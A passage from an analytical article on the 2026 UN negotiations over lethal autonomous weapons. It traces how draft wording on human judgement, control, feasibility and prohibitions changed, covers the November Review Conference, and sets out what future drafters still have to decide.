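On this view, feasibility affects the quality and degree of each measure, but not whether it is needed. An officer with an hour must assess the effects more thoroughly than one with ten seconds, but both must make some assessment. The United States even found the chair's wording too weak in one respect. It argued that saying somebody "can" limit a weapon's effects is not enough, because people must actually limit them as the law requires.

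Both the American and ICRC proposals therefore combine a required minimum with further matters of degree. They differ mainly in what belongs in the minimum. The ICRC included a way to deactivate the weapon, which the United States would require only where feasible. Neither proposed giving the person supervising the weapon a right to refuse, so an army could meet both minimums and still forbid the operator in the no-authority case to press the button.

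### How long control must last

Ireland proposed that people keep the capacity to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore objected that this seemed to require constant human control, which would contradict autonomy. It gave the example of air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds and a human probably could not intervene meaningfully. Finland added that every weapon has a point after which nobody can abort the attack, and suggested deleting Ireland's phrase.

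Norway read Ireland's proposal differently. On its reading, if the law requires a judgement at a certain moment, a person must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that moment. This does not imply constant control, but Norway also thought a judgement made before activation might not be enough, because the duty to take constant care to spare civilians can require commanders to reassess an attack when circumstances change.

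In the area case, a civilian repair crew might drive into the area 20 minutes after launch. The commander's judgement at launch that the attack would be lawful would satisfy the chair's wording. Norway's wording would also require a way to act on a new judgement, such as a recall link, if the law required reassessment. That capability would help the crew only if the commander learned they were there.

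Singapore's objection is convincing if "throughout" is read literally, but not if it is read as Norway reads it. A future court or commander may not know how Norway understood the word, so the text would have to state that meaning. Norway offered clearer wording, which referred to reassessment "required by changing circumstances".

The United States offered another solution, measures "to the extent feasible to redirect, suspend, or cancel an engagement". This would avoid requiring an air defence crew to do the impossible. But the requirement may depend on when feasibility is judged. If a manufacturer leaves out the radio to save money, the crew cannot recall the weapon in flight, even though the manufacturer could feasibly have built one that allowed it. Judging feasibility only at the time of the attack would reward the manufacturer for leaving out the means of control.

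### The last two days

On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft and explained the changes in a meeting (United Nations, 2026). The chair deleted the paragraph telling states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already had. Austria, Brazil and Germany, among others, regretted the deletion but were willing to continue.

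Another United Nations (2026) transcript records reactions to smaller changes. The words "as feasible" had been added to the paragraph on context, which Sri Lanka said turned "an imperative legal duty into a discretionary operational preference". Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, feared that states could now read the measures as "an optional menu". A speaker from Nottingham University pointed out that "human" no longer appeared before "control" in the main provision, or before "command and control" in the measures. However, Stop Killer Robots thought the draft still recognised that humans exercise control.

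The table compares some of the provisions at the three stages.

| Provision | Kind of test | December 2025 | July 2026 | Final week, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | Matter of degree | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Ban where effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Yes or no, based on matters of degree | Included | Included | Prohibitions retained in the draft of 3 September |
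| Restriction to military objects | Yes or no | Included | Removed | ICRC asked for its return |
| Limits on manufacture and transfer | Yes or no | Included | Included | Removed on 3 September |
| Explainability | Matter of degree | Only "understandable" interfaces | Included | Removed on 3 September |

Negotiators removed some of the easiest provisions to check. A court could establish whether a state had sold a prohibited weapon, or whether a weapon had attacked a tank or a bus, without deciding how much control was appropriate. The chair also proposed removing the reference to a weapon's number of engagements. Denmark welcomed this, but Norway wanted to keep the reference because requiring new authorisation after a certain number of attacks is a practical way to keep a weapon in line with its commander's intentions. Anyone with the records can also check such a limit by counting the attacks.

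The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Paragraph 25 covers a combination of weapons and other components that can find and attack targets, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, but the adopted text requires only that they are "operating together". In EJIL: Talk!, Sari doubts the chair's assurance that the two wordings mean much the same. In a military network, one sensor may find a target, another confirm it and a third device attack it, and these roles can change during a battle. It may then be impossible to say in advance which components form the autonomous weapon.

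Shortly before the adoption, the chair put two clarifications on record, according to the United Nations transcript. The test depends on what a system can do, not on its intended purpose. So if the radar-hunting weapon could also kill the crew, it is not excluded from the description just because its designers meant it to destroy equipment.

The other clarification defines a "specific group of targets" as one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined in advance, such as a particular formation. A class of objects from which the weapon chooses does not count. A weapon that looks for any enemy radar in an area therefore remains within the description, while one sent against four particular radars that the commander has identified may fall outside it, even if the weapon decides which to hit first.

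This makes the boundary fairly clear at launch, but it does not solve the problem Just Security raised about the Pentagon's definitions, in which drones arrive after the chosen tank formation has scattered.

Turkey also made a statement that evening. It denied that the references to control and judgement created a new standard, and said that "must", the strongest verb in the text, reflected only the obligations each state already had. It named six paragraphs as examples, including paragraph 37, on legal reviews, but not paragraph 36, which contained the limit on changes to a weapon's mission. The list was not exhaustive, so this omission does not prove that the measures in paragraph 36 were optional.

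### The November Review Conference

The agreement increased pressure for treaty negotiations but did not start them. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) argues that the report did not reflect all the progress in the talks but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that, before the text was public, campaign groups had criticised leading countries for moving too slowly.

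In October a group of seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee at the Review Conference, then proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a binding instrument by the middle of the conference, which ran from 16 to 20 November (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

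The conference did not agree to negotiate a protocol, and JURIST attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia. The expert group will instead continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether its document should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). If the group keeps working by consensus, a single government could prevent it from recommending a binding treaty. The law professor Ziegler (2026) describes the outcome as minimal in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

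### What the next drafters have to decide

The next drafters will have to decide what counts as "intervention". In the December draft, the human had to intervene in identifying, selecting and engaging the target. The main sentence of the adopted description no longer specifies this, and it doesn't require the intervention to be informed. A state could therefore add a confirmation button to an autonomous weapon, give an officer 20 seconds to press it, and argue that the description no longer applies. Data protection authorities faced the same problem with decisions made "solely" by machines.

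Drafters could close this gap by referring to "informed" or "effective" intervention, but the description, now the text's clearest threshold, would then depend on how much the officer understood. It would be simpler to apply the requirements for human control to every strike that a machine proposes, whether or not an officer approves it. Governments that use targeting software would probably resist this because it would greatly widen the scope of the talks.

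They also have to decide how much a weapon may change its own mission. On 3 September the chair replaced "substantially" with "material" to reduce ambiguity, but the new word leaves much the same question open. Extending a search by 100 metres may be immaterial in a desert but material beside a hospital. The text could instead require human approval for any change that adds a type of target or takes the weapon outside its approved area. Under that rule, a drone could still fly around a storm without approval.

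The text also needs a provision on authority. Requiring that an operator be able to deactivate a weapon is of little use if the operator's orders forbid doing so. One more sentence could require that anyone assigned to supervise an attack have the authority to stop it when they believe it is unlawful. This would prevent an army from citing an operator who has no power to intervene as a safeguard, though it would not guarantee that the operator noticed the danger.

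Many of these choices depend on the document's legal force. Negotiators deleted the paragraph on manufacture and transfer partly because choosing "shall" or "should" would have implied whether the document was binding. India likewise asked for verbs that would not prejudge what kind of instrument the text would become. Until that is decided, a government can reject a strict verb because the text is not a treaty, and a weaker one because it might undermine existing law.
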